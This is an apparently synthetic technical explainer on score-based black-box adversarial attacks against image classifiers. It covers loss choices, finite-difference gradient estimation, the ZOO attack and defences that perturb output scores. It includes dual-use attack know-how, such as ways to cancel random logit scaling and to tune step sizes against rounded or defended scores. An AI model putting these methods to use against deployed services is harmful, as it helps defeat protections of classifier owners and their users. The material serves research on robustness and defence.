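# Black-box attacks on image classifiers that read output scores

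## What the attacker sees and what counts as success

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class. The score is usually a probability, and the class with the highest score is the label. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that a person still sees the same thing but the classifier gives a wrong label. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate which small changes shift the scores most toward a wrong label. In a score-based query attack, the attacker doesn't use the weights, but sends a picture to the classifier, reads the scores, and uses them to decide what to change next. Sending one picture and receiving its scores counts as one query, and the classifier under attack is called the target model. The typical target is a commercial service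 whose owner keeps the weights private but lets anyone who pays send queries.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the target's labels to train a surrogate model, a second classifier that the attacker owns. They built adversarial images against the surrogate, and the target, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, mislabelled 84% of them. Later that year, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) searched for adversarial images directly on the target, greedily changing small sets of pixels to lower the true class's score.

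### The attack as a minimization

The original image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Its true class is y, and f(x) is the list of scores the classifier gives it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions for an adversarial image x̂: its highest-scoring class is not y, its distance from x is at most ε, and all its numbers lie between 0 and 1, so that it is a valid image. The difference x̂ − x is called the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation bound.

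The trouble with the condition on the label is that a label jumps from one class to another with nothing in between, which leaves a search nothing to follow. Attackers therefore replace it with a loss L, a number that falls as the classifier gets closer to an error, and solve

minimize L(f(x̂), y) subject to ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε and x̂ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) adds a further constraint, queries ≤ B, where B is the query budget. A method that would eventually find the minimum is of little use here if it needs a million queries.

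An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular class that the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, the photo collection with 1,000 classes that most of this research uses, 999 classes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one does for a targeted attack, so query counts for the two should not be compared directly.

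The bound also depends on how one measures distance. Take a toy image with four pixel values and two possible perturbations:

- A = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0)
- B = (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04)

Suppose perturbation A changes two values in an image, one by 0.03 and the other by 0.04, and perturbation B changes four values by 0.04 each. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, which is 0.04 for both. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 for A and √(4 × 0.04²) = 0.08 for B. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.04 therefore permits both perturbations, while an ℓ2 bound of 0.05 permits only A.

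Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person, and the gap between the two is much larger for real images. Inception v3, which many attack papers target, takes 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. Changing every value by 0.05 satisfies an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, but the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 26. An ℓ2 bound of 5 would limit an evenly spread change to just under 0.01 per value, but it would also let the attacker change 25 values all the way from 0 to 1.

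### What a query returns

Suppose a classifier with three classes scores a photograph of a cat as cat 0.60, dog 0.30 and fox 0.10. The kind of access determines what the attacker learns from these scores.

| Access | What the attacker learns about this image |
|---|---|
| Full gradient (white-box) | All three scores, and how each would respond to a small change in any pixel value |
| All scores | cat 0.60, dog 0.30, fox 0.10 |
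| Top-k scores, here with k = 1 | cat 0.60 |
| Label only | cat |

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker more broadly, as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. For the attacks described here, the weights are the part that matters, because the attacker can compute the gradient from them. The other three rows are all forms of black-box access, and each occurs in practice. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives Clarifai's filter for unsafe images, which had only two classes, as an example of full scores. Its label-only example is Google Photos, which tagged pictures without attaching numbers to the tags.

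Services with many classes tend to return only the top k scores. Google Cloud's Vision service, for example, returns ten labels by default, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. Its vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of labels, and as Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, an ordinary customer has no use for a score on every one. They surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for top-k scores. The literature usually assumes that the attacker sees every score, which is probably more than an attacker on a commercial service would get. The difference matters most for targeted attacks. An untargeted attacker needs scores for the true class and its nearest rival, which a list of two or more normally contains at the start, whereas a targeted attacker's chosen class may start so far down the ranking that it never appears in the list.

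Scores matter because they show progress before the label changes. Suppose the attacker alters the cat picture slightly and the scores become 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10. The label is still "cat", so an attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing, but one who sees scores knows that the cat's lead over the dog has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.24, keeps the change and tries another. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) simplify the standard attack to a loop that generates a candidate within the perturbation bound, keeps it if its loss is lower than the best so far, and stops when the label changes or the budget runs out. Generating each candidate may itself take several queries.

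An attacker who sees more of the scores needs fewer queries. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with all scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. These figures come from one family of methods from 2018, and label-only attacks have improved since. But the gap was still wide in 2023, when Suya and colleagues reported that the best label-only attack had a 20% success rate within 10,000 queries, compared with nearly 100% with full scores.

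Their result for top-k access is odder. They adapted a strong full-score attack to a setting where only the top score is visible, and a label-only attack mostly beat it. Probably nobody had yet worked out how to use the top score well, since an attacker can always ignore a score that doesn't help.

There is also evidence from defences that change only the scores and leave every label alone. Fu and colleagues tested AAA, a 2022 defence that distorts the scores so that over certain ranges the loss appears to rise when it is falling. On ImageNet, the defended classifier kept 61.7% accuracy under a standard attack. When the attack was changed to switch between lowering and raising the apparent loss whenever it stalled, accuracy fell to 41.5%. Only the attacker's use of the scores differed between the two runs.

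### Turning scores into a loss

Papers on these attacks repeatedly use three losses. The simplest is the true-class probability, which Guo and colleagues minimize. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It rises as the attack progresses, so attackers maximize it, or equivalently minimize its negative. The margin loss is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The table gives all three losses for the cat picture and two altered versions of it.

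| Scores (cat, dog, fox) | True-class probability | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 | cat |
| Version 1: 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.05 | cat |
| Version 2: 0.48, 0.51, 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.73 | −0.03 | dog |

Version 1 is the better attack when measured by true-class probability or cross-entropy, but only version 2 fools the classifier. These two losses always rank a pair of images the same way because both depend only on the true-class probability, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The margin loss also depends on that division, and it is negative exactly when an untargeted attack has succeeded.

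Some papers give much the same description but use a slightly different formula. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two highest scores, whichever classes they belong to. This gap equals the margin loss until the label flips. After that, it grows again and never goes negative, so the attacker has to check the label to know when to stop.

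In a targeted attack, the attacker must close the gap between the scores of the original class and the chosen class, rather than the nearest rival. To make the classifier label the cat a fox, the attacker must close a gap of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, compared with 0.30 in the untargeted attack.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace another weakness of cross-entropy to its gradient. A network computes raw scores, called logits, and then converts them to probabilities. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The true class has weight p − 1, where p is its probability, and every other class has its own probability as its weight. For the cat picture, the weights are −0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9999999, all the weights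 are close to zero, and rounding can turn the whole gradient into zeros. In one of their tests, on a classifier of small images, almost every entry of the gradient became zero and the attack made no progress. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no label, made the attack far more effective.

An attacker who can only query the model can run into the same problem, since a score of 0.9999999 may not visibly change if the service rounds it. Computing the margin from logits helps, though Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could make this fail too. The attacker can calculate the logit margin from unrounded probabilities, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.69.

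### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. Under an ℓ∞ bound, one step is

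new x̂ = Π(x̂ − η · sign(g)),

where g is the gradient, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, meaning a return to the nearest image that respects the bound. In words: move every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever lowers the loss. Then pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.02, and raising it always lowers the loss. The first step raises it to 0.52 and the second to 0.54. A third step would raise it to 0.56, but the projection returns it to 0.55, where it stays.

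Under an ℓ2 bound, the attacker takes a step of fixed length along the gradient itself, then shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) explain in *Prior Convictions* that the step rule differs between norms because each rule picks the direction in which the loss changes fastest locally for a step of a given size in that norm.

Such a short-sighted procedure might not work on a function as irregular as a neural network's loss, so Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, so one run did about as well as many. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD's fixed step size can still make a classifier look more robust than it is.

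Several black-box attacks use the same step but replace g with an estimate computed from the differences in score between nearby images (finite differences). Estimating g then uses most of the queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries, an attacker can take 100 steps using 100 queries per estimate, or ten steps using 1,000 queries for each, which gives a better estimate.

### Counting queries and failures

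Queries cost money and take time, and a long run of near-identical pictures may attract attention. Guo and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google charged $1.50 per thousand image queries, so a budget of 10,000 queries would cost $15 per picture. Papers often use that budget, but Ilyas and colleagues let their full-score attack run to a million queries.

The failure rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds no adversarial image within the budget, and the success rate is the share for which it finds one. Researchers normally attack only images that the classifier labels correctly, since a misclassified image would count as a success without being changed.

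Suppose an attack with a budget of 10,000 queries per image is run on six images. It succeeds on five, after 200, 300, 400, 900 and 8,200 queries, and runs out of budget on the sixth. The failure rate is one in six, or about 17%. Over the successes, the mean is 2,000 queries and the median is 400. The image that took 8,200 queries accounts for most of the difference. Real query counts are skewed in the same way, which is why Guo and colleagues consider the median more representative. Many papers still report the mean, often over successes alone, which makes an attack that fails on the hard images look better than it is.

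Papers about defences tend to report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. If a classifier labels 80% of its test images correctly and the attack fails on a quarter of those, the attack's failure rate is 25% and the robust accuracy is 20%.

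## Estimating a gradient from output scores alone

Each step of PGD requires the gradient, which consists of one slope for each pixel value. An attacker who sees only scores can still estimate a slope by changing the image slightly, querying the target again and seeing how much the loss changed. Optimizing this way, with a function's values but no computed gradient, is called zeroth-order optimization.

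### Slopes from two queries

Write L(x) for the loss of image x, v for a direction of length 1, and h for a small step along it. There are two standard estimates of the slope along v:

- one-sided difference: [L(x + hv) − L(x)] / h
- symmetric difference: [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h

A Taylor series gives the error of each. Let s be the true slope along v, c the curvature (how fast the slope changes) and t the rate at which the curvature changes. Then

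L(x + hv) = L(x) + hs + h²c/2 + h³t/6 + …

Subtracting L(x) from L(x + hv) and dividing by h gives s + hc/2 plus smaller terms, so the error of the one-sided difference is proportional to h. The symmetric difference cancels the curvature term because the terms with odd powers of h change sign in the series for L(x − hv). This leaves s + h²t/6, so the error is proportional to h². In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) show that the one-sided error is at most Kh/2, where K is a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

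Suppose that changing one pixel value by z makes the cat's score 0.60 − 0.5z + 2z² + 4z³. The true slope at z = 0 is −0.5. With a step of h = 0.1, the one-sided difference gives −0.26 and the symmetric difference gives −0.46. With h = 0.01, the one-sided difference gives −0.48 and the symmetric difference gives −0.4996.

This approach is difficult because it needs a slope for every colour value in the image, and the 299 × 299 colour images that Inception v3 takes have 268,203 values. One-sided differences can all share the query at x, so they need 268,204 queries. Symmetric differences need two queries per value, or 536,406. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), whose *ZOO* was the first attack to use such estimates on a large ImageNet classifier, point out that each evaluation can take tens of milliseconds on one graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single symmetric gradient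 would take about three hours, and at Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand queries it would cost about $805. PGD may need hundreds of gradients. Even a 64 × 64 image needs 24,576 queries for one symmetric gradient, well over the usual budget of 10,000 for the entire attack.

### Changing every pixel at once

A cheaper estimate changes all the pixel values together. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list of d independent numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, measures the slope along u, and multiplies u by that slope:

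ĝ = u · [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h.

The two queries, on opposite sides of the image, are an antithetic pair. The attacker repeats this for q directions and averages the results. (One can also derive the formula by treating the attack as a search over a probability distribution of images, which is how it entered the attack literature.)

When h is tiny, the estimate ĝ averages out to the true gradient g over random directions u. The slope measured along u is g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + g_d u_d. Multiplying it by u₁ gives the first entry of ĝ, which is g₁u₁² + g₂u₂u₁ + …. On average, u₁² is 1 and the product of two different entries of u is 0, so only g₁ remains. The same holds for every other entry.

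When h is not tiny, ĝ is still right on average, but for a slightly different function. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, worked this out, and the journal version (2017) has Spokoiny as co-author. Define the smoothed loss L_h(x) as the average of L(x + hu) over all random u. It is a blurred copy of L, in which each image takes the average loss of its neighbourhood. Moving x moves the bell curve that supplies the weights of this average. One can therefore differentiate the formula for the bell curve and leave L alone, which gives

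gradient of L_h(x) = average of u · L(x + hu) / h.

Since u averages to zero, subtracting u · L(x)/h leaves the average unchanged and produces the one-sided estimate. Averaging the formulas for u and −u produces the symmetric one. The subtraction matters in practice because, with a loss of 0.30 and h = 0.001, the unsubtracted formula multiplies each random direction by about 300, whatever the slope. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, note that the unsubtracted formula's variance grows without bound as h goes to zero.

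Smoothing also helps because L_h has a gradient even where L has a kink. However, the estimate describes L over a neighbourhood rather than at a single point, and in high dimensions that neighbourhood can be large even when h is small. A random u with 268,203 entries has a length of about 518, so h = 0.001 changes a typical pixel value by only 0.001 but moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.5.

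### A four-pixel example

In this example, an image has four pixel values and the loss is exactly linear, starting at 0.300, with a gradient g = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2) that the attacker doesn't know. To keep the arithmetic short, the directions below are mutually perpendicular and have entries of 1 and −1. Because the loss is linear, the one-sided and symmetric differences agree, so one new query per direction is enough. The step is h = 0.01.

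| Direction u | Loss at x + 0.01u | Slope along u | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.305 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.305 | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.299 | −0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.307 | 0.7 | (0.7, −0.7, −0.7, 0.7) |

The average of the last column is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2), exactly the gradient. An attacker who stopped after the first two directions would have (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which overstates the third pixel's component and gives zero for the second and fourth. Subtracting 0.1 times this estimate from the image would still lower the loss from 0.300 to 0.275.

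### How close the estimate comes

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example, the gradient has length 0.5 and each direction has length 2, so the cosine for a single row equals the size of its slope: 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. The squares are 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.49, which add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem because the four perpendicular directions span the four-dimensional space. A direction picked at random from the four therefore has an average squared cosine of 1/4, and two of them together have an average of 2/4.

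The same argument works in d dimensions. The squared cosines for d perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the set is oriented at random, each contributes 1/d on average. With q directions, the average squared cosine is q/d, as Cheng and colleagues prove, and the typical cosine is about √(q/d). Independent random directions are not exactly perpendicular, but in 268,203 dimensions they nearly are, and the rule is accurate as long as q is much smaller than d.

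| Random directions q | Queries (antithetic pairs) | Cosine with the true gradient, d = 268,203 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.137 |

With 50 directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is √(50/268,203) ≈ 0.014, an angle of 89.2 degrees. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries. One-sided differences would cover 99 directions with 100 queries and raise the cosine to 0.019, but their curvature error is larger.

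Measuring the slopes more precisely would not help much, because the error comes from the directions that the attacker has not tried. Even when the slope along one random direction is known exactly, the resulting estimate has a variance of d − 1 times the squared length of the gradient, according to *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025). Combining the slopes differently would not help either if the directions are perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues show that, given q slopes and no other information about the gradient, the best direction is the gradient's projection onto the directions tried, and the sum already computes this projection when those directions are perpendicular.

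### Why an angle of 89 degrees is good enough

This estimate is very poor by the standards of ordinary optimization. Berahas and colleagues require the error to be shorter than the gradient, but with 50 random directions it is about 73 times as long. They prove that meeting this condition with random directions takes a number of samples at least proportional to d, and conclude that the method has no advantage over estimating the gradient one coordinate at a time.

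An attacker doesn't need to meet that condition. The estimate's length hardly matters, since PGD sets the step size separately. In the sum, each direction u is multiplied by the slope along it. To first order (treating the loss as linear), each direction therefore contributes its squared slope to the progress, which can't be negative. A step against the estimate may gain very little, but it doesn't increase the loss unless curvature or errors in the scores interfere.

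The gain from a step along the estimated gradient ĝ depends on the step rule. For an ℓ2 step of fixed length, the first-order gain is the exact gradient's gain times the cosine between ĝ and the true gradient g. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the exact sign step moves every pixel value by η in the better direction and gains η times the sum of |gᵢ|. The estimated sign step gains η times the sum of gᵢ · sign(ĝᵢ), so each wrong sign subtracts from the total. Suppose the entries of g are roughly normal and have correlation ρ with the entries of ĝ. Then gᵢ is ρ times a rescaled ĝᵢ plus an independent remainder that averages out, so the estimated step achieves ρ times the exact gain. Since ρ is the cosine, an estimate from 50 directions achieves about 1.4% of the gain of an exact sign step. The fraction is somewhat higher if a few pixel values have much steeper slopes than the rest, because the estimate is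 more likely to get those signs right.

A correlation of 0.014 means that about 50.4% of the estimated signs are correct. With 268,203 values, that is about 2,300 more correct signs than incorrect ones. A step with random signs would typically change the loss by about 0.24% of the gain from using the exact gradient, and would be equally likely to raise or lower it. The estimated step changes the loss by nearly six times as much, almost always in the right direction.

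Estimating the gradient saves queries. About 73 estimated steps give the same first-order gain as one exact step of the same size, and at 100 queries each they take 7,300 queries, while the exact step takes 536,406. But most of each estimated step is random movement, which uses up room inside the perturbation bound, so the attacker has to fool the classifier with a perturbation that is mostly noise. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the 5,000 pairs allowed by a budget of 10,000 queries would add up to a movement whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.14, however the attacker divided them into steps.

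In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how much noise a perturbation can contain and still fool a classifier. For each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, they computed the true gradient, kept its sign for a chosen share of the pixel values, and set the other signs at random. They then applied a single step of size 0.05 using these signs. When they kept the correct signs for a random 20% of the pixel values, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

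Half of the remaining 80% are correct by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct in that test. The correct and incorrect random signs cancel on average, which leaves a first-order gain 20% as large as the exact step's. To match that gain with random directions, an attacker would need a cosine of 0.2, which takes about 10,700 directions and 21,500 queries. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations with mostly random signs can fool classifiers, but not that 50 directions are enough for one step. A full query budget can reach a cosine of 0.14, which is not far below 0.2, and an attack with many steps can also measure the gradient again as the image changes.

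The guarantees in optimization theory are weaker. If the attacker must keep each step short enough that curvature can't cancel the gain, a poorer direction also requires a shorter step. The decrease that Cheng and colleagues can guarantee is then proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients. With 50 directions, that is 0.019% of the decrease guaranteed for a step along the exact gradient, rather than 1.4%. The theory therefore predicts that the number of queries grows in proportion to d. But those results are about reaching a minimum, and an attack can stop as soon as the label changes.

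### Choosing the step size

So far a smaller h has always been better. With exact arithmetic it would be, but services round their scores, and computers round everything. If every value of the loss can be wrong by up to r, the error in the difference between two values is up to 2r, and dividing by a small h magnifies it. From the results of Berahas and colleagues, the worst-case error in a single slope is

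- one-sided: Kh/2 + 2r/h, smallest at h = 2√(r/K)
- symmetric: Mh²/6 + r/h, smallest at h = ∛(3r/M)

where M limits how fast the curvature can change. The first term in each grows with h and the second shrinks.

If the service rounds the cat's score of 0.60 − 0.5z + 2z² + 4z³ to two decimals, the slope of the unrounded score at z = 0 is still −0.5.

| Step h | Scores returned at +h and −h | One-sided estimate | Symmetric estimate |
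|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 and 0.61 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 and 0.67 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 and 0.82 | +0.47 | −0.13 |

At h = 0.0001, which Chen and colleagues used in all their experiments, rounding erases the change in the score. If the score had started at 0.605, the two queries would have fallen on either side of a rounding boundary and returned 0.60 and 0.61, giving an estimated slope of −50. At h = 0.3, curvature gives the one-sided estimate the wrong sign. The two symmetric estimates of −0.50 are partly luck, since without rounding the one at h = 0.1 would be −0.46.

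Here r is 0.005 and M is 24, so the formula gives a best symmetric step of about 0.086, with a worst-case error of 0.09. For the one-sided difference, K is about 5.5 over the relevant range, the best step is 0.06, and the worst-case error is 0.33, which is most of the slope. When scores are coarse, the second query of an antithetic pair is probably worth making. An attacker who can't see K or M has to find the step h by trial, and Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune.

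Random directions have an advantage with rounded scores that the √(q/d) rule leaves out. Changing one pixel value by h typically changes the loss by h times one entry of the gradient. Changing every pixel value by about h, up or down at random, typically changes the loss by h times the gradient's length, which is √d, or about 518, times as large as a typical entry. Changing all the pixel values may therefore alter a rounded score that changing one never would.

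Chen and colleagues argue that an attack rarely needs accurate slopes, since a sign step uses only whether each slope is positive or negative. Rounding does the most harm where the loss is nearly flat. Berahas and colleagues show that once the gradient's length falls below a threshold set by r and K, no choice of h can guarantee an accurate estimate, and the search may stall.

### Scores that a defender has changed

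A defender can add errors on purpose. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all the logits by a new random factor at every query, which changes the scores a great deal but never changes the label. For the cat picture with scores 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a factor of 2 raises the margin from 0.30 to 0.59, and a factor of 0.5 lowers it to 0.14. An attacker who got these two factors in a one-sided difference with h = 0.01 would measure a slope with a magnitude of about 45, even if the image had not changed.

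Random errors of this kind slow the estimate down more than they misdirect it. If the errors average to zero and the noise they leave in each measured slope is typically k times as large as the slopes themselves, the cosine falls from √(q/d) to √(q/d) divided by √(1 + k²). Noise as large as the slopes doubles the number of directions needed for the same cosine, and noise three times as large as the slopes multiplies it by ten. Those extra queries are better used on new directions than on repeating old ones, because a new direction both averages out the noise and explores more of the space. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (Hikima and Takeda, 2025) reports a compatible result, that for noise with zero mean, averaging over many random directions needs fewer samples than going coordinate by coordinate. Berahas and colleagues, who allow errors that don't average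 out, rank the two methods the other way.

The measured effect of random scaling fits this picture fairly well. Dashtbani and colleagues ran a random-direction attack on an ImageNet classifier with a budget of 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 99% of images without the defence and on 58% with random scaling factors between 0.5 and 10. The mean query count for successful attacks rose from about 1,400 to 2,600. They also tested Square Attack, a random search that estimates no gradient, on a defended classifier of small images. Averaging ten repeats of each query raised its success rate only from 40% to 55%.

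Instead of averaging over the random scaling, an attacker who sees three or more scores with enough decimals could cancel it by using a loss built from ratios of gaps between logits. The random factor multiplies every gap equally, so it does not affect the ratio of two gaps. For the cat picture, the cat–dog gap is ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.69 and the cat–fox gap is ln(0.60/0.10) ≈ 1.79. Their ratio is 0.39 whatever the factor.

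The defence of Javeri and colleagues uses no randomness, so an attacker cannot remove its effect by averaging repeated queries. For each query, it changes the scores so that their gradient points as far as possible away from the true one, while keeping the top label and staying within a fixed total distance of the true scores. With more queries, the attacker estimates this altered gradient more accurately.

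But the limit on the distance also limits how much the defence can mislead an attacker. Berahas and colleagues' error formulas cover any bounded error, including one that an adversary chooses, so r can stand for the largest change the defence makes to the loss. That change adds an error of at most r/h to a symmetric difference with step h. The longer the step, the more the defence has to change the scores to reverse the slope. An attacker who suspects such a defence should therefore try a larger h and accept more curvature error.

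## The ZOO attack of 2017, which estimates the gradient pixel by pixel

Measuring the slope of every colour value in a 299 × 299 image takes 536,406 queries, and ordinary gradient descent would use them all before making its first change to the image. At each iteration of ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, Chen and colleagues pick 128 colour values at random, measure their slopes with 256 queries, and update only those values. They compare this to training neural networks, where each step uses a small random sample of the training data.

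Estimating a slope still takes two queries, so the saving comes only from using each slope immediately. By the q/d rule, the slopes for 128 single values capture on average about 0.05% of the gradient's squared length, the same as slopes along 128 random directions. The advantage of single values is that the attacker can choose which parts of the image to focus queries on.

### The objective and its logarithm

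ZOO borrows its objective from the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest white-box attacks of the time. That attack has no fixed perturbation bound. It looks for a small perturbation by solving

minimize ‖x̂ − x‖² + c · L(x̂) subject to x̂ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

where the distance is Euclidean and the constant c sets how much the loss counts against the distance. If c is too small, the image barely moves and the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger perturbation than it needs. On small images, Chen and colleagues run the attack with up to nine values of c, starting at 0.01 and narrowing the range by binary search.

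For a targeted attack with chosen class t, the loss is

L(x̂) = max{ log f_i(x̂) − log f_t(x̂), −κ },

where f_i is the highest score among the other classes and κ is a margin of safety, which they set to zero. The loss is positive until class t has the top score, and then it stays at zero, leaving only the distance to minimize. The untargeted version uses the logarithm of the true class's score minus that of its best rival.

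Carlini and Wagner wrote their loss with logits, but *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows that the version with log-probabilities is identical. ZOO therefore minimizes the same function as the white-box attack and differs only in how it gets the gradient.

Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability. In their hardest test, Inception v3 gave a picture of a bagel a score of 0.97 for "bagel" and 0.000006 for "grand piano", the class they wanted. Doubling the piano score would be progress, but it would narrow the gap between the two scores by only 0.000006. The gap between their logarithms would fall by 0.69, from about 12.0.

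The logarithm also magnifies errors in small scores. An error of 0.000003 in the piano's score changes its logarithm by about 0.4, which ZOO's step turns into an error of about 2,000 in the slope. If the score rounds to zero, the loss is infinite. Liu and colleagues had this problem with networks whose training had made their outputs extremely confident, and added a small constant to every score to keep the loss finite.

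A defender can exploit the same weakness by adding random noise to the scores. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) found that this made ZOO succeed much less often, even when the attacker averaged repeated queries and ran twice as many iterations. Averaging over a small number of samples restored the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, which, unlike ZOO, doesn't divide a noisy difference by a tiny step.

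### Updating the chosen values

For each of the 128 values, ZOO takes a symmetric difference with h = 0.0001. All the differences start from the same image, so a graphics processor can evaluate them as one batch.

An ordinary image file can't hold a change as small as 0.0001. It stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are 0.0039 apart, so the change will usually disappear when software saves the picture. Chen and colleagues ran the classifiers on their own machines, where this problem need not arise. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attack a text-reading model through 8-bit JPEG files in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, and they point out that the step has to be large enough to survive the compression. An attacker using ZOO on a commercial service would probably need a much larger h.

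Chen and colleagues tried two rules for turning a slope g into a change. The better one was Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks. It keeps two running averages for each colour value, one of the slopes and one of their squares:

- M ← 0.9M + 0.1g
- v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

After correcting both averages for having started at zero, Adam changes the value by −η · M/√v, where η is the step size. At a value's first update, the corrected M is g and the corrected √v is the size of g, so the value moves up or down by exactly η, whether the slope is 50 or 0.05. Later moves are smaller if the measured slopes keep changing sign.

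The other rule is Newton's method, which also uses the curvature. Adding the Taylor series for L(x + he) and L(x − he), where e is the direction of one colour value, cancels the slope and leaves

curvature ≈ [L(x + he) − 2L(x) + L(x − he)] / h².

The attacker has already made the two outer queries to estimate the slope. The middle one, L(x), is the same for every value in the batch, so 257 queries give 128 slopes and 128 curvatures, compared with 256 for the slopes alone. In the earlier example, the loss is 0.60 − 0.5z + 2z² + 4z³. With h = 0.01, the outer queries return 0.595204 and 0.605196, and the formula gives the exact curvature, 4. A full Newton step divides the slope by the curvature and reverses the sign, which here gives 0.5/4 = 0.125. ZOO multiplies this step by η, and if the curvature is zero or negative, it uses the slope alone.

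Estimating the curvature takes almost no extra work, but it didn't help. Newton's method gave larger perturbations than Adam in all four of the small-image tests below. One likely reason is that the curvature estimate is divided by h², which magnifies rounding errors. If the computer stores a loss of 12 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can cause an error of about 0.005 in the slope but up to 190 in the curvature. On handwritten digits, the loss also had little curvature. That classifier's logits are linear in the pixel values except at kinks, and the logarithm in the loss cancels the curvature from converting logits to probabilities. The remaining curvature comes from the squared distance and is always 2.

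According to the notes to the published code, IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, Adam usually works better with tuned settings, but Newton's method is more stable close to the solution. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) describes a later method that, like Newton's, uses curvature. It fooled a digit classifier in about a third of the iterations that a plain zeroth-order method needed, and in about a quarter when it reused old queries.

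### Searching fewer values

At 128 values per iteration, ZOO needs about 2,095 iterations to visit every value of a 299 × 299 image once. Chen and colleagues reduce this to 24 iterations by optimizing a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. They then enlarge the perturbation to full size and add it to the original image, which keeps its full detail. The enlargement is bilinear, meaning that each new pixel is a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the small version.

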